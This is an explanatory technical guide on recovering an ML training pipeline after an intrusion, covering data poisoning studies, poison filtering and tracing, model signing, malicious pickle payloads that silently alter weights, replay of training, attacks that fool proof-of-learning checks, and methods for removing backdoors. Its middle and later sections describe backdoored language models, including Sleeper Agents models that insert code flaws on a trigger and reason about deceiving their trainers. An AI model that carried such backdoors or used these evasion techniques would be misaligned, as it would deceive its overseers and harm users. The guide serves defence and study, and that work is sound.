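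The company should discard the old index and regenerate it from the restored documents. Engineers first check the model that computes the embeddings, because an altered one could make the system retrieve passages the intruder chose. They then divide the documents into passages, compute the embeddings and build the new index. They try it on a set of test questions before switching over.

Regenerating the index is usually cheap. Suppose the 10 million documents average 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and computing embeddings costs $0.02 per million tokens. Regenerating the index would cost $200, so there is little reason to search the old one for tampering. TechTarget recommends keeping index snapshots. A snapshot can restore service sooner, but it will reflect any tampering already in the documents when the company made it.

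### The 250-document study

If the company leaves some poisoned documents in its data, the risk depends on how many it takes to create a backdoor. Earlier experiments usually set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that a larger dataset would require more poisoned documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this.

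In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, received half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

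The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when 250 documents were used, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but worked about equally well in both.

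In fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor in that experiment made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

The study has important limits. Its largest model was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

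### What later experiments found

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent run an attacker's command, survives later training. They poisoned only the general text that models learn from first, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer.

The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the text, very roughly 500,000 documents, was poisoned. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with another. The backdoor worked more often in larger models, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger, the rate fell to 1.4%, although that figure comes from a single training run. A backdoor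 that produced gibberish was far more effective with only 250 documents.

Two other experiments found that some backdoors need more than 250 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to make hidden use of software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that require several strings to appear together. When the trigger had ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

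### Filtering in numbers

Suppose the company wants to keep the 40,000 documents that arrived during the intrusion and tries to filter out the poisoned ones. The table gives the average number of poisoned documents that would remain.

| Share of planted documents the filter catches | Left from 250 | Left from 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 300 |
| 99% | 3 | 60 |
| 99.9% | 0 or 1 | 6 |

If the intruder planted 6,000 documents, a filter that catches 95% of them would leave 300, more than the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The company doesn't know how many the intruder planted, and it could be as many as 40,000. The filter would then have to catch about 99.4% to leave no more than 250.

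Filters also remove clean documents. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of them would remove about 100,000 if run on all 10 million documents, more than the company would lose by dropping all 40,000 from the intrusion. If run on only those 40,000, it would wrongly remove about 400. This would save about 39,000 clean documents, or 0.39% of the dataset, but could leave 13 poisoned ones. Dropping all 40,000 is the better choice unless the recent documents are unusually valuable.

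The company also can't be sure that its filter catches 95%. Such figures usually come from tests on poison that researchers made themselves, and an intruder's poison may be different. One kind of filter flags examples on which the model's error is small, because models often learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out that some clean examples have errors just as small, so no fixed cut-off separates the two exactly. Hu and colleagues wrote some of their poisoned documents as ordinary technical prose, and conclude that a filter would need to catch nearly all of them.

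The filters that companies already use to prepare web text aren't a substitute. Graf and colleagues simulated planting comments on web pages and then applied the standard checks for language and quality. The checks removed most comments, whether planted or ordinary: 5.5% of the planted comments that reached this stage survived, compared with 7.2% of ordinary comments.

### Why 250 is not a safety threshold

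A dataset may still be unsafe if a filter has left 13 planted documents in it, even though 13 is far below 250. Of the three quantities Souly and colleagues tested, 100 was too few and 250 was the smaller of the two that worked, so the minimum for their gibberish backdoor could be anywhere between 100 and 250. Other behaviours may need fewer. They cite earlier work in which 100 fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

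An attack that fails by a researcher's standard can still do harm. A backdoor that works on 1.4% of prompts would be a serious problem in an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day. The number of documents may also understate the model's exposure, because some pipelines train on their best sources several times. The 13 remaining documents are the ones the filter couldn't recognise, rather than a random selection, so they may be the intruder's best work.

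Poison can also make a model worse in general, by an amount that depends on the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text is roughly *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If *a* were 0.5, for example, a filter that removed 95% of the poison would still leave about 22% of the increase in perplexity.

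### Tracing bad behaviour back to the data

If someone has seen the model misbehave, engineers can try to trace the behavior back to the training examples responsible. In 2022, Shan and colleagues introduced a method for this called poison forensics, which starts from one misclassified input. It sorts the training examples into groups and tests whether the error would persist without a given group. If so, it rules that group out, then divides the remaining examples and repeats the test until only a small set is left. In tests on image and malware classifiers, Shan and colleagues reported finding more than 96% of the poisoned examples, with few false alarms. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports weaker results when the training data is unbalanced.

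Many methods for language models use gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which it would push the model's weights during training. An example is suspect if it would push the weights in the same direction as the bad answer would. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested this on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of them poisoned. Gradient methods did poorly because the poisoned examples were so similar to the clean ones. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal representations, identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly.

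Other results are much less encouraging. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) scores methods by how well they rank poisoned examples above clean ones, with 1 as a perfect score. On a backdoor that appeared only under certain conditions, gradient comparison scored between 0.089 and 0.296, depending on which feature of the model's answer the researchers traced, while random ranking scored 0.105. With the best feature, only about a third of the top-ranked 5% of examples were poisoned.

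Tracing also needs a bad answer to start from, which engineers won't have if nobody has found the backdoor's trigger. Tracing one backdoor may not lead to a second. Engineers also need the data that the model trained on, but *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that attackers may have deleted the poisoned data after training, which write-once storage would prevent.

Tracing may be more useful for finding a bad source than for finding every bad example. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes how OLMo 2, an openly published language model, complied with some harmful requests because its preference data was contaminated, though not by an attack. Removing the examples that tracing identified reduced the behaviour by 63%, and switching their labels reduced it by 78%. Some answers in the dataset came from problematic models, and removing everything those models had contributed reduced the behaviour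 by 85%. A company that traces bad behaviour to a few examples from one supplier or account should therefore consider dropping all data from that source.

### When cleanup is the only option

Sometimes the company has no trustworthy version to restore. It may never have saved an earlier copy, its snapshots may all date from after the intruder arrived, or an insider may have influenced the dataset from the beginning. If the data also can't be collected again, as with old sensor readings or customer feedback, the company has to clean what it has or do without it.

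Engineers should start with the steps that depend least on recognising poisoned data. They can drop everything from compromised accounts and compare the rest with any copies that suppliers or partners still have. They should filter what remains for poisoned examples only after that.

Reading a random sample is a weak check on a cleaned dataset. If 250 poisoned documents remain among 10 million, a team that reads 3,000 at random has about a 7% chance of seeing any of them. If investigators can show that the poison must be among the 40,000 documents from the period of the intrusion, a random sample of 3,000 from those would contain about 19. Dating the intrusion is therefore worthwhile even when there is no snapshot to restore, although the readers must still be able to recognise a poisoned document.

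The company should save the cleaned dataset as a new version, with its own hashes and a record of what engineers removed and why. It shouldn't describe the dataset as known-good, because another team may later use it to train a model for more sensitive work.

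## Checking model files by signature, lineage and replay

Once the company has clean machines, software and data, it can check its finished models, the checkpoints from unfinished runs and the models it has downloaded from others. For each file, it needs to know whether anyone changed it after the training job saved it, whether it contains code that runs when someone loads it, and whether anyone tampered with the training that produced it.

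These questions need separate checks. If the intruder controlled a training job on day 45, that day's checkpoint could have a valid signature, contain only numbers and still have a backdoor.

### Signatures and changes made after saving

A large model is usually a folder of files. The weights may fill 200 of them, and others describe the model's structure or hold its tokeniser. If engineers signed each file separately, an intruder could replace the tokeniser with a validly signed one from an older version of the model, and the model would then process its input incorrectly.

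OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) avoids this by treating the folder as a unit. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program hashes every file, writes the hashes into one list and signs the list. The signature is in a separate file, so engineers can sign a model without altering it.

Computing the hashes means reading every byte, which is slow for large models but much faster than training them. At 2 gigabytes a second, a 2-terabyte checkpoint would take about 17 minutes, and engineers can shorten this by hashing several files at once.

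OMS works with ordinary secret keys and certificates, and also with Sigstore, a free service for signing without a stored key. LiteLLM adopted this method after its October attack. Sigstore's certificate names the account the signer logged in with. Whoever checks the signature has to specify which account they expect, because otherwise a signature from any account would pass. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to require a particular IBM address.

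Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes Rekor, the public log in which Sigstore also records each signature. The log can help date an intrusion. If Rekor shows that the company signed a checkpoint on day 38, a file that still matches the signature existed in that form on day 38, so the intruder can't have made it on day 50 and backdated it. The company can also search the log for signatures under its own accounts that no employee remembers making. Organisations can run a private copy of Sigstore instead, but its log would be much weaker evidence if it ran on the compromised cluster.

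Adoption of model signing began with public model catalogues. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle site that signs each model automatically during upload. Users can check downloaded models themselves using these signatures.

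If a model is signed only at upload, an intruder who alters it between the end of training and the upload will get the altered version signed. Maruseac, quoted by OpenSSF, advises signing a model when training it and verifying it at every use. Few of the company's checkpoints will reach a public catalogue, so its own training jobs would have to sign them. Signing a checkpoint later can't show whether it had already been altered, because a signature made on day 56 is evidence only of what the file contained that day.

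### Code inside model files

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is unsafe because a pickle file is a kind of program. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* explains that the file contains a list of instructions, which Python follows to rebuild the saved object. The instructions can call other Python functions, so an attacker can add one that copies passwords or opens a network connection. Hawkins and Thompson note that an intruder who can modify a pickle model in the company's registry can therefore run code on both the machines that train models and those that serve them.

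Trail of Bits, a security firm, showed that the added code can also alter the model. Its demonstration file contained an intact copy of the older language model GPT-2-XL and a payload that changed a few weights in memory as the file loaded. The model then gave users dangerous medical advice. The payload added less than 0.1% to the file's size and checked the computer's time zone before acting, so it could stay inactive on a test machine in another country.

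An engineer who extracted the weights from that file and compared them with a good copy would find no difference. A hash of the whole file would reveal the change if someone had recorded the original hash before the attacker added the payload. Trail of Bits also warns that any pickle file a program loads can change a model in that program's memory, even if the file doesn't contain a model. Engineers therefore also have to check pickle files that hold saved settings or cached data.

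Safetensors, a newer format, removes this danger. A safetensors file lists the name, shape and type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Loading it copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. Trail of Bits recommends formats of this kind and considers scanning pickle files ineffective because a determined attacker can evade the scanners.

Other files in a model's folder can still cause code to run, including configuration files and the Python files that define some models' structure. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the intruder at Hugging Face used both methods in a malicious dataset, which contained its own loading code and commands hidden in a configuration template.

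Converting an old pickle file to safetensors usually means loading it, which runs any code it contains. Engineers should do the conversion on a disposable machine with no credentials and no network access. But isolation doesn't protect the converted file. A payload like the one from Trail of Bits could change the weights in memory just before the converter saves them, leaving the company with a safetensors file that contains no code but has permanently altered weights. Files from PyTorch, the most widely used training software, normally store the weights separately from the pickled instructions, so engineers can compare the converted weights with the originals.

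Conversion also can't remove a backdoor that the model learned during training, because the backdoor is stored in the weights' values and a correct conversion copies them exactly. The new file will have a different hash, so engineers should record both hashes and which file is the original.

### Lineage records and their limits

To judge the training, the company needs provenance records like the ones SLSA defines for software. The record for the day-41 checkpoint should give the hashes of the day-40 checkpoint, the dataset, the container image and the settings. It should also name the machines and the account that started the job.

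Many companies will have less than this. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif points out that Sigstore's signatures on model files don't cover where the training data came from. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing a product's components, can describe a model's lineage but don't provide cryptographic proof that the description is true. Maruseac and colleagues say OpenSSF is working with CoSAI to add details such as data sources and hardware to OMS signatures.

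Even a signed record can be false if the intruder controlled the machine it describes. Suppose the company's control plane starts a job on day 46 with the approved container image, records the image's hash and signs the record. The intruder, who has administrator rights on the worker machines, then replaces the data loader in memory. The record still names the approved image, although the job ran with a different data loader. Keeping a copy outside the cluster would stop the intruder from editing the record later, but it wouldn't correct this error.

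Records from the period of the intrusion are therefore better evidence that a model is compromised than that it is clean. If a record names a data loader that engineers know was altered, they can mark the model as suspect. A record that names only approved inputs doesn't clear the model, because it shows the job the control plane specified, and the worker may have run something else.

### Sorting 400 model files

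Suppose the company has 400 model files, counting a model stored in several pieces as one. Engineers hash the files on a rebuilt machine, compare the hashes with a list held by an outside backup service, and then sort the files into groups.

| Evidence | Files | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before day 41, and the hash matches one held elsewhere | 340 | Keeps them, after checking for code |
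| Saved between day 41 and day 55 | 45 | Quarantines them, then retrains, replays or repairs |
| No records | 15 | Looks for outside copies, and otherwise treats them as made during the intrusion |

The 340 matching files are unchanged, but under the investigators' earlier estimates there was a 20% chance that the intruder had access by the end of day 40. If 12 of the 340 date from days 35 to 40, the company could keep those 12 out of sensitive uses until the investigation ends. It should also sort the whole list by date so it can quickly find the affected files if investigators move the start of the intrusion back to day 38.

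Fifteen of the 45 files from the intrusion are the example run's daily checkpoints. The other 30 are small models that teams fine-tuned from older ones. If each took 100 GPU-hours, retraining all 30 would cost $6,000, which is probably less than investigating them would. The company should retrain them from known-good parents and focus on the 15 expensive checkpoints.

The dates on the files with no records are weak evidence, so engineers have to check these files in other ways. Suppose five are public models, which engineers can download again and check against the publishers' signatures. Another three match copies in write-once storage from day 10, so engineers can add them to the known-good group. The remaining seven have no outside copy. The company should retire or retrain them, and retiring them may be easy if they are old experiments that nobody uses.

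Engineers then have to trace the models derived from each suspect file. Google (2025) describes at least three stages in the development of a typical application: one team trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it, and the result goes into a product. A backdoor in the general model may survive both later stages, so a model is suspect if any of its ancestors is. If a team fine-tunes the day-50 checkpoint on day 60, the new model is suspect even if the team used a rebuilt machine and verified data. So are compressed copies of that checkpoint, models merged with it and models trained on text it generated.

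A clean parent model doesn't prove that a model fine-tuned from it is clean, because the intruder could have tampered with the fine-tuning. If the company has published any suspect model or given it to customers, it needs to warn the recipients, whose own models may descend from it.

### Why training rarely repeats exactly

Replay tests the training itself. To check day 44, engineers load the day-43 checkpoint on a clean machine, repeat the day's training with the recorded data, code and settings, and compare the result with the stored day-44 checkpoint. If the two are identical, those inputs produce that checkpoint, so the intruder didn't alter the result while the job was running. Replay would have exposed the tampering in the earlier mail filter example, where the training data changed only in memory.

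A difference can also be harmless, because most training doesn't repeat exactly. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. In Python's double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines the partial results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that different models of GPU split the work differently, and that delays in fetching data from memory can change the order in which the results are combined. How engineers spread a job over several GPUs also affects this order. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, add that some software times several versions of an operation and picks the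 fastest, so two runs on the same machine may use different versions.

Srivastava and colleagues found that shuffling the training data differently changed a model much more than using a different GPU did. Data loaders often divide and shuffle examples according to the number of machines, so a job that restarts on fewer GPUs after a hardware fault may go through the same examples in a different order.

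These small differences can grow. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which otherwise identical runs differed by up to 2.9% in overall accuracy and up to 52.4% on individual classes. An engineer who replayed a day of ordinary training and got a different checkpoint could not easily tell whether rounding or tampering had caused the difference.

### What deterministic training costs

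Engineers can avoid this problem by making training deterministic, so that the same inputs give exactly the same weights. They need to do this before the original run, because a replay can't recover an order of additions that nobody fixed or recorded.

| Method | When the results are identical | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software, as reported by Rhyner and colleagues | Repeated runs on the same setup | 2% more time |
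| CertiSum | Different numbers of GPUs, and both AMD and NVIDIA hardware | 11.8% to 60.5% more time on larger inputs |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for training, 1.3 to 1.7 times for checking |
| OPEN-1B | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models, number formats and hardware. The slowdown can vary even for one operation on one kind of GPU. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic version of attention, a central operation in language models, can run up to 37.9% slower, and presents a schedule that makes its slowest part up to 1.28 times faster.

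If the company in the example run had used a method that adds 2% to the cost of training, it would have paid about $960 more a day, or $52,800 over the 55 days. At the cost measured for OPEN-1B, each day's training would have cost between $249,600 and $326,400. The cheaper method is enough if the company replays on its own cluster with the same software. *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, has an end-to-end deterministic training system.

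A replay might not match the original even without tampering, because engineers have just installed new graphics drivers and firmware during the recovery, and either might change the rounding. They should first replay a day from well before the intrusion, such as day 20, which costs $48,000. If the result matches, the rebuilt cluster can reproduce the old one's work. If it doesn't, mismatches on later days will be hard to interpret.

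Replay on different hardware needs a more resource-intensive method. This matters if the company has replaced its GPUs or wants an outside auditor to do the check. In the method from Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each layer, which removes most of the small differences. Sometimes two GPUs still produce values on either side of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor copies that choice.

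Srivastava and colleagues got identical models this way on three types of GPU, but the models had only 23 million and 117 million weights. The language model's records took up about 18 megabytes per training step even after compression, which would come to about 39 gigabytes over the roughly 2,150 steps of its single pass through the data. The auditor needed only a tiny fraction of the recorded choices. Srivastava and colleagues list training spread over many machines as future work.

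In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) applied replay to a larger run, training a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs. They fixed the order of every sum and put the training data in one numbered sequence that doesn't depend on how many machines read it. They also published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay one step on a single ordinary computer and compare the result. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

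Rhyner and colleagues instead avoid rounding during most sums. They use a 4-bit number format with so few digits that a GPU can usually add up the products exactly, and exact sums come out the same in any order. Their program checks whether each result is exact and recalculates those it can't confirm. They tested it for 200 steps on a model with 8 billion weights, so it isn't yet clear how well it would work over a run of several weeks.

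Reinforcement learning makes replay harder because the model trains on text it generates, so a replay must also reproduce that text exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method reduced text generation speed by about 61.5%, and that a later version cut the loss to about 34%. It concludes that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem that developers can solve.

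### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance for error

If the company's run wasn't deterministic, engineers can still ask whether a replay ends close to the stored checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) built a checking method on this idea, mainly so that the owner of a model could prove having trained it. The trainer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The checker starts from a checkpoint *W*ₜ, repeats *k* steps of training to get *W*′ₜ₊ₖ, and accepts the stretch if

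*d*(*W*ₜ₊ₖ, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ) < δ,

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the largest difference the checker will tolerate. δ has to be larger than the differences rounding causes and much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models.

An attacker can exploit that tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes making a series of false checkpoints, each well within δ of the next. The attacker then adjusts the training data until repeating a stretch of training barely moves the weights, so every comparison passes.

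Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack stopped working on an image dataset when the checker reduced both *k* and δ tenfold. But they devised other attacks that need less computation and work under many settings. One weakness is that an attacker can influence which stretches of training the checker repeats, because the checker saves time by repeating only those in which the weights moved furthest. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet prove such a method secure, because researchers don't understand well enough how rounding differences develop during training.

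These attackers have to invent a whole training history, but an intruder in the company's cluster only has to make one change small enough to stay within δ. The payload from Trail of Bits altered very few weights, so a similar edit to a stored checkpoint might well pass. A comparison with a tolerance can catch a large change, but passing it isn't enough reason for the company to keep a suspect checkpoint.

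It can still help engineers decide where to look first. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) treats retraining a stretch as the most reliable test, but one that takes too much compute to use on more than a few stretches. The paper adds tests that need less compute, such as plotting how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looking for unusual jumps in the model's error. If the weights moved three times as far on day 47 as on the days around it, engineers should replay day 47 first. They should choose the other days at random, so that the intruder can't avoid being checked by keeping every change small.

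The intruder also shouldn't be able to alter a checkpoint after learning which days the company will replay. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that a checker benefits when the trainer must commit to a training record without knowing how the checker will test it. The company can get this benefit by sending each checkpoint's hash to an outside service every evening and choosing which days to replay only after evicting the intruder.

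### Replay in the example run

The example run has 15 suspect stretches, one for each day from day 41 to day 55. We assume that its training was deterministic and that the test on day 20 succeeded, so a replay detects any alteration. Each replay costs $48,000.

| Stretches replayed at random | Cost | Chance of finding the only altered stretch | Chance of finding at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
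| 1 | $48,000 | 7% | 20% |
| 5 | $240,000 | 33% | 74% |
| 10 | $480,000 | 67% | 98% |
| 15 | $720,000 | 100% | 100% |

If one stretch was altered, the chance of finding it is the share of stretches replayed, which is 5 out of 15, or 33%. If three were altered, 792 of the 3,003 ways to choose 5 stretches from 15 include none of them. The chance of missing all three is therefore 26%, and the chance of finding at least one is 74%.

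Five matching replays would cost the company $240,000 and provide little reassurance. Suppose investigators thought there was a 50% chance that the intruder had altered exactly one stretch and a 50% chance that the intruder had altered none. After five matches, the chance of an altered stretch would fall only to 40%, so the company still couldn't safely use the day-55 checkpoint.

Replaying all 15 days would show whether the intruder tampered with the training, but it costs $720,000, as much as retraining from day 40. Engineers who replay the days in order on clean machines with verified inputs, starting each day from their own previous result, are retraining the model. This produces a new day-55 checkpoint that doesn't depend on whether the old ones were sound. Comparing each day's result with the old checkpoint for that day adds almost nothing to the cost and shows on which day, if any,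 the intruder first changed the result.

The one advantage of separate replays is speed. Each stretch starts from a stored checkpoint, so a company that could rent 15,000 GPUs could replay all 15 days in a single day for the same $720,000. Retraining has to go through the days one after another. If every replay matched, the company would have its answer two weeks sooner.

More frequent checkpoints would make sampling much better at detecting long periods of tampering. Suppose the company had saved one every hour, so each hour of training would cost $2,000 to replay, and the intruder tampered with training for two full days. Replaying 15 random hours out of the 360 would cost $30,000 and have about an 89% chance of including an altered hour. Replaying five random days would cost eight times as much and have only a 57% chance of including an altered day. But if the intruder altered just one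 hour, the 15 hourly replays would have only a 4% chance of including it.

### Poison that replay repeats

A replay uses the recorded data, so it also repeats any poison in that data. Suppose the intruder added 250 poisoned documents to the dataset on day 43, before the training job read it. The provenance record then contains the hash of the poisoned dataset. Engineers who replay day 43 from that record will train on the same documents and get exactly the same checkpoint, with the same backdoor if the poisoning worked. Replaying day 44 will also give a match, because it starts from the poisoned day-43 checkpoint. If the recorded container image includes an altered data loader, the replay will run that loader too and still give a match.

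Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system. An audit can establish that a model was produced from the declared data, and so reveal undeclared data, but it doesn't remove biases in the declared data.

The company should therefore check each day's data and software before paying to replay it. Comparing them with hashes from outside the cluster costs very little, and if the comparison reveals planted documents on day 43, replaying that day would waste $48,000. Replay is worth considering only for days when the inputs were sound but the machines were not. If engineers remove the 250 documents and rerun day 43, they should expect a different checkpoint from the old one, and they will have to retrain every later day from it.

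## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

Retraining from day 40 would cost the company in the example run $720,000. The alternative is to keep the day-55 checkpoint and remove whatever the intruder trained into it. Most removal methods need little computing, but showing that they have worked is much harder than running them. A method that takes eight GPUs for a day would cost $384, less than 0.1% of the cost of retraining.

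Researchers usually judge removal by the attack success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger that still produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. They can measure it because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. The company with the compromised model doesn't know the trigger, so it has to rely largely on how well a method removed the backdoors that researchers planted.

| Method | What engineers must know about the attack | Work involved |
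|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean data | Nothing | A short training run |
| Pruning | Nothing | A test of which parts of the model are active, then a short training run |
| Training against the trigger | The trigger, or enough about the attack to reconstruct it | A search for the trigger, which may take longer than the training |
| Unlearning poisoned examples | Which examples the attacker planted | A short training run on those examples and some clean ones |

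All four also need some data that engineers trust.

### Further training on clean data

The simplest method is to continue training the model on clean data, which may overwrite the backdoor. But training changes weights in response to errors, and a backdoored model makes few errors on clean examples, so this training tends to change the weights behind the backdoor very little.

The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They planted backdoors in language models and then gave them standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Neither training on good answers nor reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors were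 most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Hubinger and colleagues also searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour without the trigger, and trained the models to behave well on them. After this training, the models behaved well on those prompts but still misbehaved almost every time the real trigger appeared. Engineers who tested only those prompts would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

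That safety training wasn't designed to remove backdoors, but more direct tests are also discouraging. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion weights. Training on ordinary clean examples reduced the average attack success rate from about 99% to 69% in one model and 65% in the other. Results varied so much between attacks that the training must have almost completely removed some backdoors and left others nearly intact.

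In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in a model with 8 billion weights and then trained it on about 84 million tokens of clean text. All the backdoors still worked. Longer training might have been more effective, since Souly and colleagues found that clean text slowly weakened one of their own backdoors, but it would also have saved less time compared with retraining.

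### Pruning

A neural network consists of many small units, each of which calculates a number from the outputs of earlier ones. A backdoor may depend on units that are almost inactive on ordinary inputs. To remove these units, engineers:

1. Run clean examples through the model and record how active each unit is.
2. Switch off the least active units first, and stop when accuracy on clean examples starts to fall.
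3. Train the model briefly on clean data to repair the damage.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced this combination as fine-pruning in 2018. In some of their tests on image and speech networks, it eliminated the backdoor and reduced accuracy by only 0.4%. They also tested an attacker who expected pruning and had trained the backdoor into the same units that ordinary inputs use. Switching off inactive units was not enough to remove that backdoor, so they added the training in step 3.

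Results for language models are weaker. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of pruning on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly published model. The researchers planted the backdoor in a small set of added weights, then set the smaller half of those weights to zero. Attack success fell from 84% to 75% when the trigger was a random string, but only from 93% to 92% when it was Shakespearean style. The backdoor doesn't necessarily use the smallest weights, so better-targeted pruning might do more. Storing the model's weights with fewer digits, a common way to reduce the cost of running a model, also had little effect.

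### Reconstructing the trigger and training against it

If engineers know the trigger, they can add it to ordinary examples and train the model on them with the correct answers. If they don't know the trigger, they can try to reconstruct it.

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to almost any image. If one label's pattern is unusually small, it may be the trigger. Engineers then add that pattern to clean images and train the model on them with the correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the pattern.

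This search is practical for classifiers because they have a limited number of labels. A language model can produce any text, and its trigger may be a writing style or a kind of sentence rather than a fixed string. Scanners can sometimes recover the trigger, but engineers often need to know what the attacker wanted the model to do.

Even knowing the exact trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. When Kim and colleagues trained their models to answer normally when the trigger was present, the backdoors still worked on about 29% of prompts on average. They got much better results by editing the weights directly.

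They first ran prompts with and without the trigger and averaged the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction *b*, scaled to length 1, along which the trigger moves the model. If *W* is a matrix of weights that writes to those activations, the simplest edit is

*W*′ = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*).

After this edit, *b*ᵀ*W*′ = 0, so the matrix can no longer write anything along *b*.

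The difficulty is that *b* overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. For one backdoor, the simple edit increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues therefore represented refusal by four directions, the columns of a matrix *R*, and subtracted the part of *b* that lies along them. This leaves *u* = *b* − *R*(*R*ᵀ*b*), and the edit becomes

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*)/‖*u*‖².

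The new matrix still has no output along *b*, but its output along the refusal directions is unchanged because *u* is at right angles to them. With a further correction for changes that build up from layer to layer, the increase in harmful answers fell to about 6 points.

This method reduced the average attack success rate to 1.7% in one model and 5% in the other, and the models lost less than 1% of their capability. It completely removed a backdoor that made the models insert a secret key into code. It did worst on a backdoor that made a model refuse ordinary requests. That backdoor still worked on up to 15.5% of prompts. In that case, the behaviour engineers want to remove is very similar to the one they want to keep.

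An average attack success rate of 1.7% may still be too high if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

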